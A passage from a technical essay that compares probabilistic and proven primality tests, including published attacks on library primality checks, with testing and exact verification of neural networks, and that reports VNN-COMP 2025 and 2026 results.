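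People had reasons other than the missing proof for not using Miller's test. Most number theorists believed the hypothesis, and any programmer who agreed could have run all the bases at any time since the 1970s. Those who wanted a proof preferred ECPP or the cyclotomic test, which were faster in practice. ECPP also produces a certificate, while anyone who doubts the result of Miller's test has to run it again in full. Most other users stopped after a few bases. The November proof made the guarantee unconditional without changing the test, so the remaining 79,000 bases are no faster to run. Whether they are worth running depends on how often a composite number passes the first few.

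## Testing without proof: Miller–Rabin and Baillie–PSW

How often a composite number passes a test with a few bases depends on the number and on how the bases are chosen. The Miller–Rabin test uses random bases, and a theorem limits the chance that any given composite number will pass. The Baillie–PSW test makes no random choices and has no such theorem, but nobody has found a composite number that passes it.

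### One round of Miller–Rabin

A round takes an odd number $n$ and a base $a$, and looks for a square root of 1 other than 1 and $-1$. Modulo a prime there is none, because a prime that divides $x^2 - 1 = (x-1)(x+1)$ must divide one of the two factors. The tester writes $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd and computes

$$a^d,\; a^{2d},\; a^{4d},\; \ldots,\; a^{2^{s-1}d} \pmod n,$$

where each value is the square of the one before. The number passes if the first value is 1 or if any value is $-1$, which is the same as $n-1$ modulo $n$. Every prime passes. One more squaring would give $a^{n-1}$, which is 1 by Fermat's theorem, and going back from there through the square roots, the first value that is not 1 has to be $-1$.

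Take $n = 91$, which is $7 \times 13$. Here $n - 1 = 2 \times 45$, so there is only one value to compute. With base 3,

$$3^{45} \equiv 27 \pmod{91}.$$

Since $3^{45} \equiv 27 \pmod{91}$, which is neither 1 nor 90, 91 is composite. Fermat's condition alone would not have shown this with base 3, since $27^2 = 729 = 8 \times 91 + 1$ and therefore $3^{90} \equiv 1$. With base 9, 91 wrongly passes the round because $9^{45} = 3^{90} \equiv 1$.

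Of the bases from 1 to 90, 18 fool the test in this way. Michael Rabin and Louis Monier proved that for any odd composite number $n$ above 9, at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with $n$ fool the test. Bases that share a factor with $n$ always show that it is composite.

Schoof gives a short proof. For $n$ to pass, the base raised to a fixed exponent must be 1 modulo every prime factor of $n$ or $-1$ modulo every prime factor. If $n$ has $t$ different prime factors, there are $2^t$ equally common patterns of signs, and only two of them have all signs equal. With three or more prime factors, at most a quarter of the bases can therefore pass. With two, at least half of the bases fail because the power is not $\pm 1$ modulo at least one factor, and the signs agree for only half of the rest, so again at most a quarter pass. If $n$ is a power of a single prime, at most a fifth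 pass.

The number 91 reaches the limit exactly. Of the bases, 72 share no factor with it. For 36 of these, the 45th power is $\pm 1$ modulo both 7 and 13, and the two signs agree for 18, a quarter of the 72.

If the tester picks $k$ bases independently and at random, a composite number passes all $k$ rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$. Forty rounds reduce this bound to $2^{-80}$, about one in $10^{24}$. For a 1,024-bit number, they take a hundredth of a second at the speed assumed earlier of 4,000 bases a second. Miller's deterministic test, which removes the remaining doubt, takes 20 seconds.

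In the second volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth gave a well-known version of an old argument that this doubt is too small to matter. After 25 random rounds the chance of error is below $10^{-15}$, and a hardware fault or cosmic radiation is much more likely to have corrupted a bit. The argument applies to proofs too, since a computer running AKS is exposed to the same faults. ECPP is better protected, because a second computer can check its certificate. But the argument depends on the program being correct, and program errors have turned out to be a much bigger problem than cosmic rays.

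### The chance that a number which passed is composite

The bound $4^{-k}$ limits the probability that a composite number passes $k$ rounds, but someone who has just generated a prime wants to know the probability that a number that passed is composite. About one in 355 random odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. If every composite number passed a single round a quarter of the time, about 88 composites and one prime would pass out of 355 numbers, so about 99% of the numbers that passed would be composite.

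In practice the risk is far smaller, because very few composite numbers have as many fooling bases as 91 does for its size. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, worked out how much smaller. They considered a program that picks random odd numbers of $b$ bits, gives each one $k$ rounds with random bases, and outputs the first number that passes them all. The probability that the output is composite is less than

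$$b^{3/2}\, 2^k\, k^{-1/2}\, 4^{\,2 - \sqrt{kb}} \qquad \text{for } 3 \leq k \leq b/9 \text{ and } b \geq 21.$$

For 1,024 bits and three rounds this is below $2^{-89}$, whereas the worst-case bound is only $1/64$. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* showed that for this program the chance is at most $4^{-k}$ for every length from 2 bits up and any number of rounds $k$. It is therefore safe to read $4^{-k}$ as the chance that a new prime is composite, but only because the test catches typical composites so easily.

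For anyone who generates their own primes, this supports premise 2 of the warning, that the faster method errs so rarely that its users lose nothing. Three rounds are enough at 1,024 bits, and a proof would only rule out an error too unlikely to matter. However, this result assumes that the number was chosen at random, which the bound of Rabin and Monier does not require.

### Baillie–PSW

Robert Baillie, Carl Pomerance, John Selfridge and Samuel Wagstaff developed the test that carries their initials in 1980. It consists of one Miller–Rabin round with base 2, followed by a test that uses Lucas sequences. For whole numbers $P$ and $Q$, such a sequence starts with $U_0 = 0$ and $U_1 = 1$ and continues with

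$$U_j = P\,U_{j-1} - Q\,U_{j-2}.$$

With $P = 1$ and $Q = -1$ these are the Fibonacci numbers. If $n$ is an odd prime that doesn't divide $Q$, and $D = P^2 - 4Q$ is not a square modulo $n$, then $n$ divides $U_{n+1}$. For the Fibonacci numbers $D$ is 5, which is not a square modulo 13, so 13 divides the 14th Fibonacci number, $377 = 13 \times 29$. A composite $n$ usually fails this divisibility test. For example, 33 does not divide the 34th Fibonacci number, 5,702,887.

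The test can't directly check whether $D$ is a square modulo $n$, because $n$ may be composite, so it uses the Jacobi symbol $(D/n)$ instead. This symbol is quick to compute without factoring $n$, and if $n$ is prime, it is $-1$ exactly when $D$ is not a square modulo $n$. The test takes the first $D$ in the list $5, -7, 9, -11, 13, \ldots$ with symbol $-1$, and sets $P = 1$ and $Q = (1-D)/4$. It then usually applies a stricter version of the divisibility condition, just as a Miller–Rabin round is stricter than Fermat's condition.

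Each half rejects some composites that the other accepts. The smallest composite that satisfies the simple Lucas condition is $323 = 17 \times 19$, but $2^{161} \equiv 257 \pmod{323}$, so it fails the round with base 2. The smallest composite that passes the round with base 2 is $2{,}047 = 23 \times 89$, which fails the Lucas condition.

A Lucas test with random parameters has a worst-case error bound of $(4/15)^k$ after $k$ rounds, except for some products of twin primes. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) added bounds for random numbers. Neither kind of bound applies to Baillie–PSW, because it always uses base 2 and derives its Lucas parameters from $n$, so repeating the test on the same number always gives the same result.

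The case for Baillie–PSW rests on searches for composites that pass it. Jan Feitsma listed all 118,968,378 composites below $2^{64}$ that satisfy Fermat's condition for base 2. *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW Primality Test* (Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff, 2020) reports that none of them passes the Lucas test. This exhaustive check proves that Baillie–PSW is always right below $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Primes for cryptography are far larger, and for them the only evidence is that no failure is known. Part of that evidence comes from Primo, a program that makes elliptic-curve certificates. It runs Baillie–PSW on every intermediate number, and the certification would fail if a composite passed, which has never happened.

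### Why counterexamples should be rare, and why there may be infinitely many

Baillie and colleagues also explain why the two halves work so well together. If $p$ is a prime factor of $n$, the condition for base 2 usually requires $n$ to have a particular remainder on division by a large factor of $p - 1$. The Lucas condition usually requires the same for a factor of $p + 1$. Each happens with probability very roughly $1/p$, so if they were independent, both would happen with probability $1/p^2$. The sum of $1/p$ over all primes is infinite, while the sum of $1/p^2$ is finite, which suggests that infinitely many composites pass one half but only finitely many pass both. However, the two events are not really independent, and some of the factors involved are much smaller than $p$.

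Pomerance argued in 1984 for the opposite conclusion. His construction looks for a composite $n$ such that, for every prime factor $p$, $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ and $p + 1$ divides $n + 1$. It starts from a large number $T$. Let $Q_1$ be the product of all primes below $T$ that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and $Q_3$ the product of those that leave remainder 3. Then collect all primes $p$ between $T$ and $T^m$, for some fixed $m > 4$, that meet these conditions:

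- $(p-1)/2$ is a product of different prime factors of $Q_1$.
- $(p+1)/4$ is a product of different prime factors of $Q_3$.
- $p$ leaves remainder 3 on division by 8, and 5 is not a square modulo $p$.

Let $n$ be the product of an odd number of the collected primes. If $n \equiv 1 \pmod{Q_1}$ and $n \equiv -1 \pmod{Q_3}$, all the divisibility conditions hold, and $n$ passes both halves of the test.

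Such products should exist because there are so many to choose from. The collection should contain about $T^m/(\log T)^2$ primes, which gives about $2^{T^m/(\log T)^2}$ possible products. Since $Q_1 Q_3$ is roughly $e^T$, about one product in $e^T$ should have the right remainders, which still leaves an enormous number of counterexamples. Nobody has proved that the collection is this large or that the remainders are spread evenly enough.

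Pomerance's argument gives no method for finding a counterexample. Chen and Greene, in *Some Comments on Baillie-PSW Pseudoprimes*, assembled 1,248 primes whose products may include about 740 counterexamples, but there are nearly $2^{1248}$ products to search. Baillie and colleagues expect counterexamples to be extremely rare among numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits, which are the ones people test. The infinitely many counterexamples that the argument predicts might be so large that their logarithms exceed the number of electrons in the universe. If so, AKS has an advantage over Baillie–PSW only on inputs that nobody will ever test.

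The inventors have offered money for a counterexample since 1980, starting at $30. According to MathWorld's *Baillie-PSW Primality Test*, the prize later rose to $620, but maxal (2007), on the website Open Problem Garden, lists that sum for a variant based on Fibonacci numbers. As of October 2026, nobody knew of a composite number that passes the Baillie–PSW test.

Baillie and colleagues also proposed a stronger test. It uses a companion sequence $V_j$, which follows the same rule as $U_j$ but starts with $V_0 = 2$ and $V_1 = P$. If $n$ is prime and $(D/n) = -1$, then $V_{n+1} \equiv 2Q \pmod n$. When $D = 5$, the parameters $P = Q = 5$ replace the Fibonacci parameters. With this choice, only five composites below $10^{15}$ meet the condition on $V_{n+1}$, compared with 2,402,549 that meet the simple Lucas condition. A program can compute $V_{n+1}$ with little extra work while computing $U_{n+1}$.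 Baillie and Wagstaff each offered $1,000 for the first counterexample to the stronger test, or for a proof that none exists.

Mathematicians use Baillie–PSW routinely. Some version of it is in Maple, Mathematica, PARI/GP, SageMath and the number theory library FLINT. Mathematicians have methods of proof available and still choose a test with no bound on its error, as premise 3 of the warning describes.

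### Composites built to deceive

Cryptographic software sometimes has to test numbers that it did not generate. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over a public line, starting from public numbers that may come from a server or a standard. One of these numbers, $q$, should be prime. If it has only small prime factors, an eavesdropper can compute the secret. In 2016 the developers of socat, a data transfer tool, announced that a 1,024-bit number their program used as a prime was not prime. They could not rule out that someone had planted it.

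In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) constructed composites, as an attacker would, designed to pass the primality tests in widely used libraries. Some have the form $n = (2x+1)(4x+1)$, where $x$ is odd and both factors are prime. For exactly a quarter of the bases that share no factor with $n$, Miller–Rabin wrongly reports $n$ as probably prime. For example, $x = 3$ gives $n = 91$.

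OpenSSL, the most widely used of these libraries, chose its bases at random. But by default it set the number of rounds using the average-case results of Damgård and colleagues, which gave two rounds for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. The documentation listed an error probability below $2^{-80}$, which is correct for random numbers. A 2,048-bit composite from the recipe passed with probability $1/16$, the worst-case bound for two rounds.

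Other libraries used bases that an attacker could predict, and the theorem of Rabin and Monier does not apply to those. GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on $n$. The attackers generated numbers from the recipe until they found one for which all the bases were fooling ones. This took 33,885 core-hours and produced a 1,024-bit composite that always passed 15 rounds, the minimum its documentation called reasonable.

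Several libraries took their bases from a fixed list of small primes. Albrecht and colleagues attacked these with a method that François Arnault published in 1995. It builds $n$ from several primes, linked by simple equations, so that no base on the list is a square modulo any of them. Such an $n$ passes the test for every base on the list. Whether a prime $a$ is a square modulo $p$ depends only on the remainder when $p$ is divided by $4a$. Each base therefore restricts the possible remainders of the factors, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines these restrictions into one. The method then searches for primes that satisfy it. A longer list of bases makes $n$ larger but doesn't stop the attack.

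| Library | How it chose the bases | Composites that passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | at random, two rounds from 1,300 bits up | 1 time in 16 |
| Bouncy Castle (C#), Diffie–Hellman check | at random, one round | 1 time in 4 |
| Botan, weaker Diffie–Hellman check | at random, six rounds | 1 time in 4,096 |
| GMP | determined by $n$ | always, up to 15 rounds |
| Go before version 1.8 | determined by $n$ | always, up to 13 rounds |
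| Mini-GMP | values of $x^2 + x + 41$ | always, up to 101 rounds |
| JSBN | at random from the primes below 1,000 | always |
| Cryptlib | the first primes in order, at most 100 | always |
| LibTomMath, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL | the first primes in order, at most 256 | always |
| Java, Crypto++, Go from version 1.8 | Miller–Rabin with a Lucas test added | none found |

Some of these failures would have let an attacker read traffic. For Botan's weaker check, Albrecht and colleagues could build a 160-bit composite $q$ that passed once in 4,096 attempts. It reduced the work of breaking the exchange to about $2^{28}$ steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. OpenSSL avoided this attack because it also requires $2q + 1$ to be prime, and they knew no way to build a useful composite under that restriction.

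In response, Botan added a Lucas test and more rounds, WolfSSL switched to pseudorandom bases, and Bouncy Castle replaced its check with a list of approved parameters. OpenSSL's defaults remained weak against chosen inputs. GMP made no change at first but adopted Baillie–PSW in version 6.2.0.

Albrecht and colleagues recommended Baillie–PSW wherever possible. It takes about as long as three rounds of Miller–Rabin in PARI/GP, and Arnault's methods for fooling each half of the test are so different that they seem hard to combine. The recommendation is strange because a theorem matters most when an attacker may have chosen the number. Miller–Rabin with enough random bases has a proven bound on its error, whatever number an attacker chooses, while anyone who found a way to construct counterexamples to Baillie–PSW could fool it every time. In practice, Baillie–PSW has the advantage that programmers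 can't weaken it by asking for too few rounds.

*A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* removes that risk and keeps the bound. The programmer supplies only the number, and the answer is correct with probability at least $1 - 2^{-128}$ for every input. Sixty-four random rounds are enough for this bound. The test was also 17% faster than OpenSSL's default on random odd 1,024-bit numbers, so speed did not justify the weaker setting.

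### Which of the two the testing of networks resembles

Miller–Rabin picks its bases at random, and each one has at least a three-quarters chance of exposing a composite $n$, even if an attacker chose $n$, as long as the attacker can't predict the bases. The bound of Damgård and colleagues also requires the tested numbers to be random, so it doesn't apply when someone else picks them. Baillie–PSW has no randomness, and above $2^{64}$ people trust it because nobody has found a composite number that passes.

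Testers can also choose a network's inputs at random, but no theorem guarantees that a faulty network fails on some minimum share of them. The network with three ReLU units described earlier fails on one input in 10,000, and a thousand random inputs miss the failure 90% of the time. If every faulty network failed on at least that share of inputs, about 550,000 random inputs without a failure would be as reassuring as 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin. But there is no such minimum, because larger weights can make the failing interval arbitrarily narrow.

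Random inputs do support a weaker claim. If a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from the source the network will face in use, and sees no failure, then the failure rate on that source is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Like the average-case bound for primes, this statistical guarantee does not cover inputs chosen to make the network fail, or inputs from a source that has changed since the test.

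Testing by attack is closer to Baillie–PSW, since in both cases people rely on determined searches having found no failure. But the evidence for Baillie–PSW is much stronger. People have run the same fixed procedure on billions of numbers for more than 40 years, an exhaustive check found no failures up to $2^{64}$, and there is a mathematical reason to expect few beyond it. A newly trained network has no such history, and a record of failed attacks on one network does not carry over to the next.

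This weakens premise 4, that verifying networks is to testing them as AKS is to Miller–Rabin. People who chose Miller–Rabin over AKS gave up certainty but, if they used it correctly, kept a proved bound on the probability of error for every input. Engineers who choose ordinary testing over verification usually have no such bound. To get one, they need a method in which the tester supplies the randomness and a theorem covers every input. One such method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer.

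## How an exact verifier works and how far it scales

An exact verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a specification, which states exactly what the network must do there, and tries to prove that the network meets the specification on the whole region. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An exact verifier is meant to be both, which can take a lot of computing time.

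### One network, bounded three ways

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units, $a$ and $b$:

$$y = a - b, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. It holds with no margin, because $y$ is 0 for negative $x$, equals $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger $x$. A verifier computes bounds for each unit and combines them, because nobody could graph the output of a network of realistic size.

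Interval bounds do this with the least computation. Since $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $x - 0.5$ lies between $-1.5$ and 0.5, $b$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Therefore $y$ is at most $1 - 0 = 1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest $a$ with the smallest $b$, although $a$ is 1 only at $x = 1$, where $b$ is 0.5.

A linear relaxation keeps track of how both units depend on $x$. In general, a relaxation replaces a network's exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the unit's graph lies below the straight line between its two ends, and above any line $\alpha z$ with a slope between 0 and 1:

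$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For the example this gives $a \le 0.5x + 0.5$ and $b \ge \alpha(x - 0.5)$, so

$$y \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5 - \alpha(x - 0.5) \;=\; (0.5 - \alpha)\,x + 0.5 + 0.5\alpha.$$

Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a correct bound, but some bounds are tighter. With $\alpha = 0$ the right-hand side can reach 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it can reach 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the $x$ drops out and the bound is 0.75. This relaxation cannot give a smaller bound, because at $x = 0.5$ it allows $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0$.

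The verifier closes the remaining gap with branch and bound. It splits the problem into one case where $a$ is off and one where it is on, and bounds each separately. If $x \le 0$, then $a = 0$ and $b \ge 0$, so $y \le 0$. If $x \ge 0$, then $a$ is exactly $x$, and taking $\alpha = 1$ for $b$ gives $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Since $y$ is at most 0.5 in both cases, the property holds.

The verifier never had to split $b$. If the upper bound on $y$ in one of the cases had still been above 0.5, the verifier would have split that case again. The search always ends, because once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear on the remaining inputs and the bound is exact. Finding an input with $y$ above 0.5 would have ended the search sooner, since that input would be a counterexample.

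### The same method on a graphics processor

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the 2025 and 2026 competitions and uses this method on networks with millions of weights. It passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, mostly by matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics processors do best. Its bounding library uses PyTorch, in which many researchers train networks, and can process many cases of the search in parallel. Earlier exact verifiers typically passed each case to a general-purpose solver, which is hard to run in this way.

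The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes. The program starts with some initial slopes and improves them by following the gradient of the bound, as training does with weights. In the example, this would move $\alpha$ to 0.5 and the bound to 0.75.

The β is a multiplier that adds a case's condition to the bound. Suppose the program is computing a lower bound on $y$ in the case $x \ge 0$, and still uses the old range for $b$. Then $b \le 0.25x + 0.25$, so $y \ge 0.75x - 0.25$. Over the whole interval from $-1$ to 1, the right-hand side can fall to $-1$. But $x$ is not negative in this case, so subtracting $0.75x$, with β equal to 0.75, leaves a valid lower bound, $y \ge -0.25$. The program could have cut the interval at 0 here. In a deep network, the condition usually concerns a unit many layers from the input, where no such cut is possible, but the multiplier still works.

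Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the team also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and uses a commercial solver for small networks. A technique new in 2025 discards parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample, and it cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

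### What no relaxation and no known search can avoid

Better relaxations don't remove the need for splitting, because relaxing units one at a time has proved limits. The larger of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 is $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The linear relaxation bounds this by $0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5$, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers in a way that makes relaxing its units one at a time exact on every range of inputs. Hadi Salman and colleagues had found a similar barrier by experiment in 2019. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that any such relaxation could give for a set of image classifiers, and these bounds left most of the gap between what could be proved and what attacks could break.

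Splitting removes the gap, but each split can double the work. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

A translation from 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. Give every variable of the formula an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", add the unit

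$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - p - (1 - q) - r\bigr),$$

which is 1 if all three alternatives fail and 0 if at least one holds. One output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ over all inputs, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that proves that the first output stays below 1 whenever the second is 0 has proved that nothing satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

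Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample is a short certificate that a property fails, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every property that holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is possible. By contrast, every prime number has a short certificate that it is prime.

Exact verification is therefore not galactic in the strict sense, because it has no polynomial bound on its running time and engineers do use it, on problems where the search happens to stay small. AKS, by contrast, has a polynomial bound but loses in practice to methods with weaker running-time guarantees. Exact verification resembles the CDCL solvers that practitioners use for SAT in both respects, and one verifier, NeuralSAT, is built around CDCL.

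A galactic algorithm is worth using only on enormous inputs, whereas an exact verifier works well on small networks and falls behind as they grow. Faster machines also help the verifier less. If a method's running time grows as the sixth power of the number of digits, a computer a thousand times faster can handle numbers about three times as long in the same time. In the worst case, the same speedup lets a verifier handle about ten more splits.

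### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or gives up. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits may total at most six hours. In 2025, the limits per instance ranged from 20 seconds for sentence classifiers to 480 seconds for traffic signs, with 100 seconds for several image benchmarks.

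Each team chose among three rented machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two each had a single graphics processor with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and no answer scored zero. Teams could tune their tools for each benchmark, but had to fix the settings before the organisers published the final instances.

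Seven tools completed the competition. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and the French tool PyRAT. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on all 25 benchmarks, as percentages of the instances. The last nine rows are the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
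|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 74.7 | 25.3 | 0 |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| cGAN (generated camera images) | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 50.0 | 14.5 | 35.5 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0 |
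| CORA (image classification) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 12.2 | 72.8 | 15.0 |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 60 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (objects seen by a moving camera) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 94.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
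| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 1.7 million | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 200 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 46.9 | 53.1 | 0 |
| CCTSDB (traffic signs) | 100,000 | 39 | 28.2 | 71.8 | 0 |
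| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 80 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 84.1 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| ReluSplitter (networks rewritten to be harder) | 13,000–625,000 | 220 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 |
| Traffic Signs (networks with two-valued weights) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 94.4 | 5.6 | 0 |
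| ViT (image classification by transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| YOLO (object detection) | – | 72 | 84.7 | 0 | 15.3 |

Across both tracks, α,β-CROWN proved 1,984 of 3,448 instances (58%), refuted 1,197 (35%) and left 267 (8%) undecided. Four image-classification benchmarks (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA and ViT) account for 198 of the undecided instances.

These shares are a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a network picked at random. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the designers removed instances that a basic relaxation could prove. For ViT, they also removed instances that an attack could refute. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, including these three.

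### The 2026 edition and a verifier written by AI

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again. In the main track it proved 1,982 of 3,373 instances and refuted 1,182, leaving about 6% undecided. The share it decided rose from 64.5% to 80% on CIFAR-100 but stayed near 62% on the small transformers. It also left 22 of 60 instances undecided on classifiers trained to make proofs easier, though this set deliberately included hard cases.

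A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the known techniques and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, came eleventh. Much of the effort in exact verification used to be the years of expert work needed to build each tool. That effort is now falling quickly, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

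Another newcomer, SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of what exact search adds to testing. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline that runs a standard attack and then tries a relaxation without splitting. On four benchmarks that α,β-CROWN decided completely, the attack found every failure, so an engineer could have called a network safe whenever the attack found nothing and made no mistakes. There were 662 failures among the sentence classifiers, 29 for malware, 24 for the rewritten networks and 8 for distorted digits.

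That supports premise 2 of the warning, that the faster method errs so rarely that its users lose nothing. Results on other benchmarks are evidence against it. The attack missed 9 of the 47 failures in the ACAS Xu networks. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples from attacks, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

The result also depends on the kind of testing. SobolBox spreads sample inputs evenly over the region, then searches near the most extreme outputs. In 2025 it found only 215 of the 647 failures among the sentence classifiers, which are small networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. SobolBox treats a network as a black box, so it can't follow the slope of the output directly.

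### How large a network can be

The largest network in either edition is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG16 instances in both editions. But a large network can be easy to verify if the input region is small, and some of these instances change only one pixel out of 50,176. In a small region, most units stay on or stay off for every input, and only the units that can switch need splitting.

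How far a verifier scales also depends on the number of inputs. The cGAN and TLL benchmarks contain networks with more than 60 million parameters but only five and two inputs, respectively, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of splitting on the units. ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes, by rewriting it so that units that never switched now do. In 2025, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 22% of the resulting instances.

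In several benchmarks, the designers shrank the networks so that verifiers could handle them. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 13 million times as many. The YOLO benchmark keeps the output format of a well-known object detector but replaces its main part with a much smaller network and uses 52-by-52-pixel images.

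Networks that control a machine or read a few sensors are often already small enough for an exact verifier. The Collins RUL networks, which estimate the remaining life of mechanical parts in aircraft, have at most 262,000 parameters, and their designers presented them as a realistic case for future avionics. α,β-CROWN decided every instance in both years.

### When the verifier is wrong

A theorem about a method doesn't guarantee that the program implementing it is correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, so a tool has to be right in 15 of every 16 answers to break even. But the penalty applies only if someone can show that the answer is wrong, so a claimed proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

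In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because of rounding. They published two sets of results, one that required a strict violation and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the network's output violated the property only within a small tolerance, the counterexample still earned points but could no longer discredit another tool's proof. The counts of incorrect answers in the main track changed a great deal with the rules:

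| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The counts don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer traced its errors largely to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples, and anyone who ran the network on those counterexamples would see they were invalid. SobolBox's developer doesn't claim that it is sound. With the tolerance, 403 of its answers on the 2025 sentence classifiers counted as wrong, nearly as many as the 413 properties it correctly declared true.

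The false proofs are the serious errors. All 50 properties in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench are false by construction, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each. But CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12, and the strict scoring credited both tools for these answers. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN had refuted 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be false. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rules and last when the tolerance was applied.

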